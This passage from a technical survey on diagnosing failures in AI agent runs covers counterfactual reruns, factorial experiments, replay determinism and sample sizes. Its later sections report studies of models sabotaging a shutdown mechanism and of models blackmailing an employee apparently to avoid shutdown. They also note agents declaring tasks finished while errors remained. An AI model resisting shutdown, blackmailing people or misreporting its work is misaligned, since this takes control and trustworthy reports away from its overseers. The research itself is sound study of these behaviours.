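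The opposite mistake is to conclude that a step did not contribute to the failure because correcting it did not help. Suppose the refund agent pays one customer the wrong amount and also mistakenly cancels another customer's order, and either error alone would make the run fail. If an experimenter corrects only one error and the agent still makes the other, the run fails again. Each correction scores zero, and DoVer would list both diagnoses as refuted, although the agent has to avoid both errors to succeed.

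Failures of this kind seem to be fairly common. In ReplayRCA, 5 of the 62 runs were not repaired by any model in any continuation. The average repair was 13.4 points for the 13 runs in which the checker had found at least three kinds of error, and 73.5 points for the 12 runs that lacked just a refund and an e-mail. One good action can prevent several later errors if it comes early enough, but not if those errors have separate causes.

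### Whether this very run would have succeeded

Even a perfect placebo doesn't show whether the recorded run would have succeeded with the correction. Suppose that, from a given state, the agent succeeds in 50 percent of continuations whether it takes its original action or the corrected one. The causal repair is zero, but someone who has to account for the recorded failure may still ask whether the correction would have prevented it.

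The answer depends on how the chance events in the actual run relate to those in the counterfactual run. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 determines all the chance events in a continuation, and the original action leads to success when that number is below 0.5.

| The correction leads to success when | Success rate with the correction | Chance that it would have saved the failed run |
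|---|---|---|
| The same number is below 0.5 | 50 percent | 0 |
| A new, independent number is below 0.5 | 50 percent | 0.5 |
| The same number is 0.5 or above | 50 percent | 1 |

The correction changes no run's outcome in the first row and reverses every run's outcome in the third. The success rates are the same in all three rows, so no number of reruns can distinguish them.

Reruns do set limits on this chance, which is Pearl's probability of necessity. If p is the success rate after the original action and q the rate after the correction, it lies between

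max(0, (q − p) / (1 − p)) and min(1, q / (1 − p)).

The range is narrow when the correction has a large effect. In the run with the faulty e-mail, p was 0.2 at step 43 and q was 1 for seven of the models. If these rates were exact, both limits would equal 1, so the new e-mail would certainly have saved the run. For the two e-mails that succeeded four times out of five, the limits are 0.75 and 1. For looking up the right order at step 34, p is 0 and q is 0.6, so both limits are 0.6. The range is widest for corrections that help only a little on average, or not at all.

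To get a single number, one has to assume something about the luck. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed an assumption that suits choices between several options, and applied it to simulated medical treatment. Suppose a model gives option i the probability p_i. The sampler draws an independent random number g_i for each option from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the option with the largest value of

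log p_i + g_i.

This procedure selects each option with exactly the probability p_i. To find out what would have happened under other probabilities, one keeps the numbers g_i, inserts the new probabilities and checks which option now comes first. If nobody saved the original numbers, one can draw new ones consistent with the recorded choice. Another option can replace the chosen one only if its probability was multiplied by a larger factor, a property Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability.

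Suppose the refund agent would enter €20 with probability 0.3 and €30 with probability 0.7, and it entered €30. A correction earlier in the run changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Under the Gumbel-max assumption, the probability that the agent would have switched to €20 is (0.6 − 0.3)/0.7 = 43 percent. If the rerun's random draws are independent of the original run's, it is 60 percent. The highest value consistent with the probabilities before and after the correction is 86 percent. When there are only two options, the Gumbel-max assumption gives the lowest consistent value, because it implies that an agent never switches away from an option that the correction has made more likely.

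Language models sample each token from a probability distribution, so the method also works for text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2025) used it to generate the text that a model would have written if the prompt or the model itself had been changed.

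For a long agent run, the stability assumption is weaker than it seems, because it applies to each token separately and not to the outcome of the run. Once the corrected run contains one extra word, the random numbers that determined the refund amount in the original may determine the wording of a greeting instead. From then on, the two runs use the same random numbers for mostly different choices, and the answer approaches the one for independent randomness. Matching the numbers by step or by tool call instead of by token would give a different answer about the same failed run. The success rates of reruns are equally consistent with all of these ways of matching.

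## Experiments that separate rival explanations

Changing a step may make a failed run succeed without showing why the original step caused the failure. If the refund agent fails after reading a false policy, it may have believed the policy, or the document may have confused it in some other way. Each explanation calls for a different fix. To choose between them, an experimenter has to create versions of the run whose results should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

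### Three explanations for one failure

Suppose a customer asks for compensation for 20 late orders. The policy tool returns a long, oddly formatted page that puts the compensation at 15 percent, although the true rate is 10. The agent drafts the refunds one by one in a file and pays nothing until the list is complete. With the ordinary policy page, nearly all the drafts are right. With the false page, many are wrong, and repeated runs produce different lists. Three explanations would account for this:

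- The agent believes the false rate and applies it.
- The length and odd format of the page disrupt the agent, whatever rate the page contains.
- Early mistakes in the history make the agent more likely to make others, much as Lee supposes that one deviation leads to the next.

To test the rival explanations, the experimenter saves each run after the tenth draft, edits what the agent will see, and lets the agent continue from there many times. The score is the share of the last ten drafts that are correct. The first ten don't count because one of the edits corrects them.

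| What the agent sees | If it believes the false rate | If the odd page disrupts it | If mistakes breed mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| False page | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| True page of the same length and style | Accurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |
| False page, with the rate corrected after draft 10 | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
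| False page, with the agent's mistakes corrected after draft 10 | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |

The three explanations predict different patterns of scores, so clear results would rule out two of them. If more than one is partly true, the scores will fall between the predicted patterns, and the experimenter will have to compare the sizes of the scores.

The type of mistake is also evidence. A draft of exactly 15 percent suggests that the agent used the false rate, while a skipped order or an arithmetic error doesn't. If the agent believed the false rate in every run, its lists would be wrong but identical. Belief in the rate can therefore explain the differences between runs only if the agent accepts the rate in some runs and questions it in others.

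A theorem in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many continuations this takes. For two possible causes, the best decision rule picks the wrong one with probability at most

½ × β₀ × ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ.

Here β₀ measures how similar the existing evidence would look under the two explanations, and each ρ does the same for one new check. The measure is 1 if the evidence is equally likely under both and 0 if it rules one of them out. Suppose the log fits both explanations equally well, so that β₀ is 1. If a continuation succeeds 80 percent of the time under one explanation and 20 percent under the other, then ρ is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8, and 11 continuations bring the bound below 5 percent. If the rates are 60 and 40 percent, it takes 113. Rereading the log doesn't lower the bound, because it adds no evidence that depends on which explanation is right.

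### Setting the mediator

In this design, the agent's early mistakes may mediate the false rate's effect on the later drafts. The total effect is the difference in accuracy between runs given the false page and runs given the true page of the same length and style. The direct effect is the effect of the false rate when the early mistakes are held fixed. The indirect effect passes through those mistakes, so it is the relevant one for the claim that mistakes lead to more mistakes.

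Assigning the page at random does not randomise the mistakes. Suppose early mistakes have no influence on later drafts, but the agent notices that the rate conflicts with another document in half of the runs with the false page. Of the runs where it notices, 20 percent contain many early mistakes, and the agent gets 80 percent of its later drafts right. Of the runs where it doesn't, 80 percent contain many early mistakes, and it gets 20 percent of its later drafts right. In runs with many early mistakes, the agent will then get an average of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 percent of later drafts right, compared with 68 percent in runs with few. Early mistakes will appear to reduce later accuracy by 36 percentage points, but the difference comes from whether the agent noticed the conflict.

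During the run, the false page can make the agent doubt the rate, and this doubt confounds the effect of the mistakes on the later drafts. Adjusting for the doubt in the usual way would also remove part of the page's effect, and the agent may never have written its doubt down. The experimenter can avoid these problems with a second coin toss after the tenth draft, which decides whether to leave the mistakes in place or correct them. Agents that doubted the rate are then equally common in both groups.

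Tossing another coin for the false rate gives a factorial design, one that tries every combination of the changes. Invented results could look like this:

| | Mistakes left in place | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False rate left in place | 40 percent right | 60 percent right |
| False rate corrected | 80 percent right | 90 percent right |

Early mistakes lower the agent's performance by 20 points when the false rate is in view and by 10 points otherwise. The false rate directly lowers performance by 40 points if the mistakes remain and by 30 if they are removed. The two causes therefore interact, and each one's share of the total drop depends on which the experimenter corrects first, as with the wrong draft and the careless review.

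The natural indirect effect still can't be measured, but an experimenter can approximate it by inserting the first ten drafts from a randomly chosen run with the true page into a run with the false page. This measures the average effect of reducing mistakes to their usual level in runs with the true page.

The edits also need more care than the tables suggest. If the experimenter corrects only the page, the agent can still infer the false rate from an earlier draft of €30 on a €200 order. If the experimenter corrects only the drafts, the agent may infer from ten refunds at 10 percent that the page is wrong. It would be safer to treat every trace of the 15 percent rate as part of the falsehood, and to count only unrelated slips, such as transposed digits, as mistakes. A further group, in which the experimenter only rephrases correct drafts, would show whether editing itself does harm.

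VERSE includes tools for a related experiment in which the later steps stay the same. The system improves the software around an agent by having a language model propose and test changes. One tool reruns subsets of a failed run's steps to find a small set that still produces the same error, which reduced the median run from 129 steps to 8. Another removes or replaces a single step and replays the rest. Testing steps this way is much better than guessing, since a language model that read the logs located a planted fault to within one step only 57.3 percent of the time.

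However, replaying the recorded steps holds the agent's later choices fixed, so it measures only the direct effect of removing a step. If we removed the step where the refund agent read the false page and replayed the rest, the replay would still pay the wrong amounts, and the page would look irrelevant. The eight remaining steps are enough to produce the error in the software environment, but they don't show what led the agent to take them.

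### Errors in a model's own history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task to test whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The model received a list that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named a word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

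A dose-response experiment varies the amount of a suspected cause in steps. Here, the suspected cause was errors in the model's history. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which shows that length alone reduces accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Models with over 200 billion parameters had nearly perfect accuracy with an error-free history, but errors still reduced it.

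Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for success may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may weaken the influence of past turns. They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent resembled this effect. That estimate is much weaker evidence, since an agent may repeat a mistake because its original cause is still present.

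A steady trend is hard to dismiss as an accident of one edit, but anything else that grows with the dose could also produce it. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, show how much this can matter. They saved runs of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and inserted one to three turns in which an action failed and left the game unchanged. For comparison, they inserted the same number of neutral turns with matching token counts. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, relative to the unedited history:

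| Turns added | Failed actions, a quarter of the way through | Neutral turns, same place | Failed actions, halfway through | Neutral turns, same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed actions lower the score by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral turns do, and this gap doesn't clearly grow from one turn to three. Without the neutral turns for comparison, we would conclude that every additional error makes the agent worse. With three turns, neutral text alone produces about two-thirds of the loss. This fits earlier findings, listed in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), that models do worse on longer inputs even when the extra material is whitespace.

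The effect is also small compared with the correlation in ordinary runs. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1 percent of runs without failed actions and in 6.7 percent of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40 percent of the text. The amounts of failure text are not directly comparable between the two cases, but hard tasks probably account for much of that 33-point gap.

Deleting one failed turn raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points in a different set of runs. Deletion both removes the errors and shortens the text. *When to Forget* (2026) could help separate these effects because it compares keeping a block of failures, replacing it with a summary, and deleting it, all from the same saved state.

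Agents may also learn from past errors. In the recorded runs of *When to Intervene* (2026), agents recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors when an earlier error had the same type, and from 47.5 percent when it had a different type. This is again only a correlation, which could also arise if some types of error are both more frequent and easier to repair.

### Replacing one earlier reply

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. Its method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", then replays the user's recorded messages while the model regenerates all its later replies. The paper applies this method to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7 percent of these, at least one replacement improved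 the result.

With about six replacements per conversation, though, some conversations would have improved by chance. For 40 conversations with one model, the researchers therefore also regenerated the later replies without replacing anything. Compared with these reruns, 57 of 219 replacements improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 made no difference. The average gain was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.15 in the main experiment, which compared each edited conversation only with the original.

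Even a real gain doesn't show what was wrong with the reply, because the replacement removes its mistakes, useful content and length together. Li and colleagues tested length separately by replacing all the earlier replies at once. Replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" produced an average gain of 0.069, and repeating the word to match the reply's length produced 0.068, so shortening the history does not seem to explain the benefit. Across all conversations, replacing the replies helped on tasks that require calling functions (+0.22) but hurt on programming tasks (−0.13), presumably because some of the discarded replies contained useful code.

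### A clean history over a damaged world

Correcting an agent's mistakes in its history is harmless only if the mistakes have no effects outside the history. In the refund design, the experimenter must also correct the draft file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the history and the environment disagree.

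The experiment used 319 saved states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, for example the wrong venue for one day of a week. Two other models then continued from each state with one of four histories and the wrong value still in the grid. The score was the share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, that ended up correct.

| History | Entries correct (percent) |
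|---|---|
| Original | 50 |
| Agent's action rewritten as if it had entered the correct value | 44 |
| Neutral note added | 51 |
| Note added that names the mistake and gives the correct value | 66 |

Both the rewritten action and the truthful note contain the correct value, so both edits should have helped if the models merely copied values they could see. Plausibly, the rewritten history makes the entry look finished, so the model leaves it alone. But the two edits also differ in who appears to be speaking, where the text appears and whether the wrong value remains visible. More runs reached the 24-step limit after the rewritten action (80 percent) than after the truthful note (60 percent), which may account for some of the difference.

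In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the history and the environment independently. They stopped an agent just after it had changed a database. They then reported the change to the model as a success or a failure, and set the database to its state before or after the change. Over two models, the whole task succeeded at these rates:

| Message in the history | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
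|---|---|---|
| Success | 28 percent | 49 percent |
| Failure | 45 percent | 38 percent |

This experiment needs a factorial design, testing each message with each database, because averaging over the databases hides opposite effects. Reporting success instead of failure lowers the success rate by 17 points with one database and raises it by 11 with the other, for an average drop of only 3 points. However, the messages differ in more than whether they are true, since the failure message also explicitly states that no data changed.

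Agents also create such disagreements themselves. In the planning task, agents declared 1,074 of the original runs finished, and in 393 of these the grid contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as set.

### Crossing models with harnesses

Factorial designs can also separate the contribution of a model from that of its harness, the software that builds its prompts, runs its tools and handles errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models with three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks, twice each:

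| Model | Minimal harness (percent solved) | Improved harness (percent solved) | Full harness (percent solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by 2.5 to 5. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends on which models and harnesses were tested, because the researchers picked models with similar scores on a public ranking and designed the harnesses to differ. They also counted six cases in which two models swapped ranks between harnesses, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, or one success in 200 attempts.

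The improved harness shortens the context, simplifies the tool descriptions and retries failed calls all at once, so the experiment does not show which of these changes helps. Testing every combination of the three would take eight versions of the harness. With 100 runs of each version, comparing the 400 runs that include a change with the 400 that do not would give an estimate of its effect.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a perturbation test that they had not run. It would shuffle the order of retrieved passages, or multiply the numbers in tool results by random factors that typically deviate from 1 by 1, 5 or 10 percent, and count how often the final output differs from that of clean runs. Shuffling leaves the facts unchanged, so it would measure disruption fairly cleanly. Altering the numbers could change the output either because it disrupts the agent or because the agent believes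 the new values. An agent that calculates a refund from an altered order value should reach a different amount, but the test would count this as instability.

### Why a model resisted shutdown

Researchers have used the same approach to investigate why some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, a more alarming behavior that Palisade Research reported in 2025. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut down the computer. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might have been unsure whether finishing the problems took priority over allowing the shutdown.

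A team at Google DeepMind rebuilt the situation and edited it. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the next problem at once, as it was supposed to, in the following shares of 1,000 episodes:

| Situation | Compliance (percent) |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84 |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100 |
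| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100 |

Compliance with the clearer instruction doesn't separate the explanations, because a model with a moderate survival drive might also obey it. The test in the last row is more informative because it keeps the shutdown but removes the conflict with the task. A strong survival drive should have caused resistance in that test and when the model expected to be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied 100 percent of the time in all three situations, over 500 episodes each.

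The instruction about precedence also included a direction to keep asking for problems, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 percent may come from that addition. The measure of compliance was also strict, since even listing the files first counted as resistance. In its reasoning, the model often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so its behavior may be weak evidence of how it would respond to a shutdown it believed was real.

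Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive and agreed that it came largely from a drive to complete the task. But they found that some models still resisted after being told that shutdown takes precedence. They added that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behavior. The Google DeepMind team tested Palisade's clarified prompts and also found them less effective than its own.

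Researchers still disagree about what the result means. An agent that resists shutdown to finish a task could do so with almost any task, which is what some safety researchers fear. Because a clear instruction can override this kind of resistance, others consider it less dangerous than a lasting desire to survive. The experiment is good evidence against a strong desire to survive in this setting, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because both sides expected the task to matter.

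### Text the model would not have written

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an experimenter can edit a single thought. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with four models, using a scenario where models blackmail an employee, apparently to avoid being shut down. They deleted a sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. The model often repeated the idea a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until it no longer reappeared.

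Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. This suggests that the statements about survival do not drive the decision, though a survival motive could still shape the plan without appearing in a sentence of its own.

If inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning has a weak effect, the cause may be a poor edit and not an unimportant idea, because the model can easily ignore or contradict a sentence that doesn't fit the reasoning before it. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or another run of the same model, changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. The effects were much larger when they instead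 sampled many possible next sentences from the model at that exact point and kept one with the desired meaning. Some kinds of sentence chosen this way stopped blackmail altogether.

In the refund design, it would therefore be better to sample several drafts for each order from the agent itself and insert a correct one. But an agent that nearly always accepts the false rate may never write a correct draft. When it does, the draft may include a remark that the page looks wrong, and inserting that remark would change the agent's beliefs as well as its record of mistakes.

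Macar and colleagues also used written reasoning as a mediator. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and selected chains of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

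This separates the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of seeing the hint. But a chain chosen because it ends in answer B will tend to make B more likely as more of it is copied, even if it was written without a hint. To isolate the hint's contribution, researchers have to compare this rise with the rise from chains that also end in B but were written without a hint.

### Setting internal activations

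Differences inside a model can suggest mechanisms that don't appear in its text. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CauTrace, which applies small classifiers to a model's activations to score seven functions, such as retrieving knowledge, committing to an answer and checking it. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the ratio of checking to commitment averaged 4.17 in correct answers and 1.07 in answers the researchers classed as full hallucinations.

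Hard questions could explain both the missing checks and the wrong answers, so too little checking may not have caused the failures. The same problem arises with the length of recorded runs. In addition, the ratio comes from a classifier, which may respond to some other feature of such answers.

Testing whether checking matters requires changing how much the model checks, and prompts are an unreliable way to do that. Ding and colleagues wrote misleading prompts that each targeted one of the seven functions, for instance by discouraging the model from checking. The targeted function changed the most in only 15.2 to 16.6 percent of cases, compared with 14.3 percent expected by chance. They also steered a model's activations directly, and in a 7-billion-parameter model, several of the internal scores moved as predicted. This shows that the scores respond to intervention, but the causal claim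 also requires the model to fail less often after steering.

Li and colleagues tested the link to the outcome more directly with activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. Where replacing an earlier reply had changed the model's later behavior, they copied the state from the original conversation into the edited one, one layer at a time. If that state carried the effect of the edit, restoring it should undo part of the benefit. On a task that turns data into text, the patterns across layers in two sets of conversations had a correlation of 0.46. But in the second set, the confidence intervals for the layers chosen in advance included zero, and the researchers do not claim to have found a state that carries the effect.

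Patching has the same weakness as inserting a foreign sentence. The copied state comes from another conversation, so it may give the model a combination of activations that the model would never reach by itself. The state also encodes other information, such as the topic or length of the original reply, and any of this could cause a change in the outcome.

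## Practical difficulties of experiments on long runs

Many of the experiments described so far require returning an agent to an earlier step and running it from there many times. On a run of 60 or 100 steps, returning the agent to that step can itself fail. When it works, the experiment is expensive, so researchers study only a small part of the failures they collect.

### Rebuilding the state

To restore a coding agent's environment, Shen and colleagues started a fresh copy of the task's container (an isolated software environment) and reran the recorded commands in order. After each step, they compared the output, the changed files and the command's exit code with the record. Before collecting any runs, they wrote 26 rules for ignoring harmless differences, such as timestamps, temporary file paths and memory addresses.

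Even so, only 70 of 94 runs replayed without a mismatch. In the other 24, the median first mismatch came at step 17. In 22 of those 24, the first mismatch was in the printed output, not in the files. For example, commands had printed random tokens, identifiers that the version-control program git generates when it sets work aside, or items from an unordered data structure.

Shen and colleagues discarded these runs instead of patching them. Suppose the refund agent's payment tool gives each refund a random reference number. A refund numbered R-0017 in the recorded run becomes R-4821 in the rebuilt environment, but the agent's history still contains R-0017. If the agent looks up that number, the tool finds nothing, and the agent may decide that the payment failed and pay again. The experimenter could change the number in the history, but the agent would then continue from a text that the original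 agent never saw. Most such differences are probably harmless, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones are.

The check was also looser than the word "exact" suggests. According to the published counts, the output matched as it stood in 28 of the 70 runs, only after its lines were sorted in 32, and only when character order was ignored in 10. Ignoring character order makes 12 and 21 count as a match. Files were compared separately, which reduces the risk of missing a real difference.

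Discarding runs that can't be replayed changes the sample. Shen and colleagues could replay 90 percent of the runs that had hit the 100-step limit and 60 percent of the longer runs in which the agent had submitted an answer. They added only six replacements, matched by length and how the run ended. Runs that had hit the limit made up 31 percent of the failed runs they tried to rebuild and 38 percent of those they kept. Replacements also can't bring back the runs that relied on randomised tests or on git's random identifiers.

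Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by building an environment for replay. Their simulated back office is a single data structure, and every tool gives the same result for the same state and arguments. Before each intervention, the software repeats all the earlier actions and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. The agent's instructions also state a fixed date, so the real date can't affect which orders count as late. The drawback is that the results come from a simulation.

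Live websites are much harder to restore. Ma and colleagues saved each agent's earlier messages and browsing history, but a saved address may lead to a page that has since changed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends snapshots, simulated tools or recorded tool outputs. Recorded outputs are enough up to the step the experimenter changes. After that, the agent may open pages that weren't visited in the original run, and only a snapshot or simulation can supply them.

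Some actions should not be repeated. Running a hundred continuations from step 40 of the refund run with real tools could send a hundred payments and a hundred e-mails. Shah therefore excludes real tools with side effects and demonstrates *Causal Agent Replay* on simulated tools.

Restarting could itself alter the agent's chance of success. To check, Shen and colleagues ran eight continuations from step 0 for each of five failed runs and compared them with the eight original attempts at the same task. None of the five differences was statistically significant, but with only eight runs on each side, even 0 successes against 4 would not have been. In total, 14 of the 40 continuations succeeded, compared with 18 of the 40 original attempts. A placebo replay is a better safeguard because it goes through the same restart.

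### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, repeated requests to a hosted model can produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and getting exactly the same result each time. This is a counterexample to the common explanation that the text varies because a GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

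The server processes requests together in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment, which the experimenter can't control or see. Batch size affects how the server splits long sums, and so how it rounds them. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the two fours are added first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

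Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". An agent writes many thousands of tokens in a long run, and a single different word can lead to a different search.

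Variation between reruns at temperature zero has little effect on estimates of a success rate, because most agents run above temperature zero anyway and the experimenter averages over many continuations. But it rules out designs that need exact repetition, such as the experiments on committees of agents whose reruns were identical, or attempts to reuse the random draws of the original run.

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can use arithmetic that doesn't depend on the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some improvement. The most widely used open serving programs have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's mode, which cut the slowdown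 from about 62 to 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

Hosted services rarely offer deterministic output. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that one request for it can slow a whole batch, including other customers' requests, by 56 percent in one test. *CoRun* (2026) gets 15 to 324 percent more throughput than batch-independent arithmetic by controlling the shape of each computation. It works best when all requests need deterministic output, so it would suit a laboratory running thousands of continuations.

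The deterministic modes also don't always give identical results, which matters for replay. In the original run, the model generates its reasoning one token at a time. In a replay, it receives the same text as part of one long input, and the server may calculate it differently. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens in these two cases. For Llama3.1-8B, one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode gave identical scores in all 296 comparisons between batches, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generated text and the same text as input. Other configurations matched every time. For Gemma3-4B, every deterministic mode they tested had mismatches in both types of comparison.

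Different scores change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied, but that will happen over a long run. Qin and colleagues built an inference engine with a formal proof of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. An experimenter using another engine has to test whether outputs repeat with the particular model and settings. A deterministic engine makes each continuation repeatable, but estimating a success rate still takes many continuations with different random seeds.

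### When a provider changes the model

Providers update hosted models, and the experimenter can't freeze them. Suppose an agent fails in March, when 30 percent of continuations from a certain step would have succeeded. In June, after an update, the experimenter tests a useless correction at that step, and 50 percent of continuations succeed. The correction appears to add 20 points to the March rate. A placebo replay in June would also succeed 50 percent of the time, which would show that the correction did nothing.

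The placebo only works here if both kinds of continuation run over the same period, ideally in random order. Even then, the experiment measures how the new model continues a history that the old model wrote, and the new model might never have reached that point itself. If the provider withdraws the old model, the logs remain, but nobody can run more continuations with it or repeat the experiment.

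Only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, completely solve the problem of providers changing their models. Canale and Soulis took 66 percent of their items from open-weight models partly for this reason, and published every model's identifier, settings and dates of use. Shah reports how often the model repeats the recorded action when given the recorded history. A sudden fall in that rate would suggest that the provider had changed something.

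### How many continuations it takes

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of continuations with its original action and a share q with a corrected one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

continuations of each kind.

| Success rates to be told apart (percent) | Continuations of each kind |
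|---|---|
| 50 and 10 | 17 |
| 50 and 30 | 90 |
| 50 and 40 | 384 |

Estimating the chance of success before each step of one failed 60-step run takes 5,400 continuations, at 90 per step. Testing a correction and a placebo at every step of the same run takes 10,800.

Shen and colleagues needed only 331 with their adaptive search. On average, 111 went into the coarse search, 35 into narrowing down the drops, 72 into confirming the largest one, and 58 into finding the point of no return. The remaining 55 went into testing the steps the judges had named.

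This saving makes false alarms more likely, because the coarse search runs only eight continuations from each checkpoint. If the agent's chance of success is 50 percent at two neighbouring checkpoints, the estimate will still fall far enough to trigger a closer search 23 percent of the time, and the method will use more continuations looking for a drop that doesn't exist.

Repeating the coarse search with fresh continuations gives some idea of the noise. Over 30 checkpoints in ten runs, the median difference between the two estimates was zero. But the agent never succeeded in either round at 15 of these checkpoints, which accounts for much of the agreement. The estimates differed at nine of the other 15, once by 38 points.

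The researchers also simulated searches that used fewer continuations. Leaving out the confirmation stage reduced the number from 276 (excluding those used to test judges' labels) to 147, but also reduced the share of exact answers from 28 to 16 percent. A search with fewer checkpoints used 230 continuations and was as accurate as the full search. Starting from the step that GPT-6.1 Sol had selected saved only 21 continuations, because the chance of success seldom fell there. For most purposes, looking for a stretch of several steps would be better than looking for a single step.

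### Testing many steps at once

An experimenter who tests 60 harmless steps at the 5 percent level should expect three of them to look harmful. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Detecting a fall from 50 to 30 percent then takes about 200 continuations of each kind instead of 90, and testing all 60 steps takes about 24,000 continuations.

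Splitting the work into two stages takes less computation. The experimenter uses a rough search to pick out, say, three steps, then tests only those with new continuations. Correcting for three tests raises the number of continuations needed per step from 90 to about 120 of each kind, or 720 in all. The continuations from the search must not count in the second stage, because they were used to choose the steps.

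For a claim about agents in general, the experimenter should usually add failed runs rather than continuations. Canale and Soulis used five continuations per correction, but when they recalculated the results with only one of the five, a diagnoser's average score changed by just 3.2 points. They had 62 failures, while telling apart two diagnosers whose true scores differ by 10 points would take about 84, and a difference of 5 points would take 337. With one continuation per correction, they could have included more failures, but the result for any single failure would have been almost meaningless.

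### The cost of rerunning

Canale and Soulis report that their whole study, including pilots, took 66,074 model calls, with 822 million input tokens and 141 million output tokens. The 6,258 continuations accounted for 39,451 of those calls, or only about six steps each, because many started near the end of a run. The study also used small models as agents. The researchers estimate that continuations with a leading model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing per intervention.

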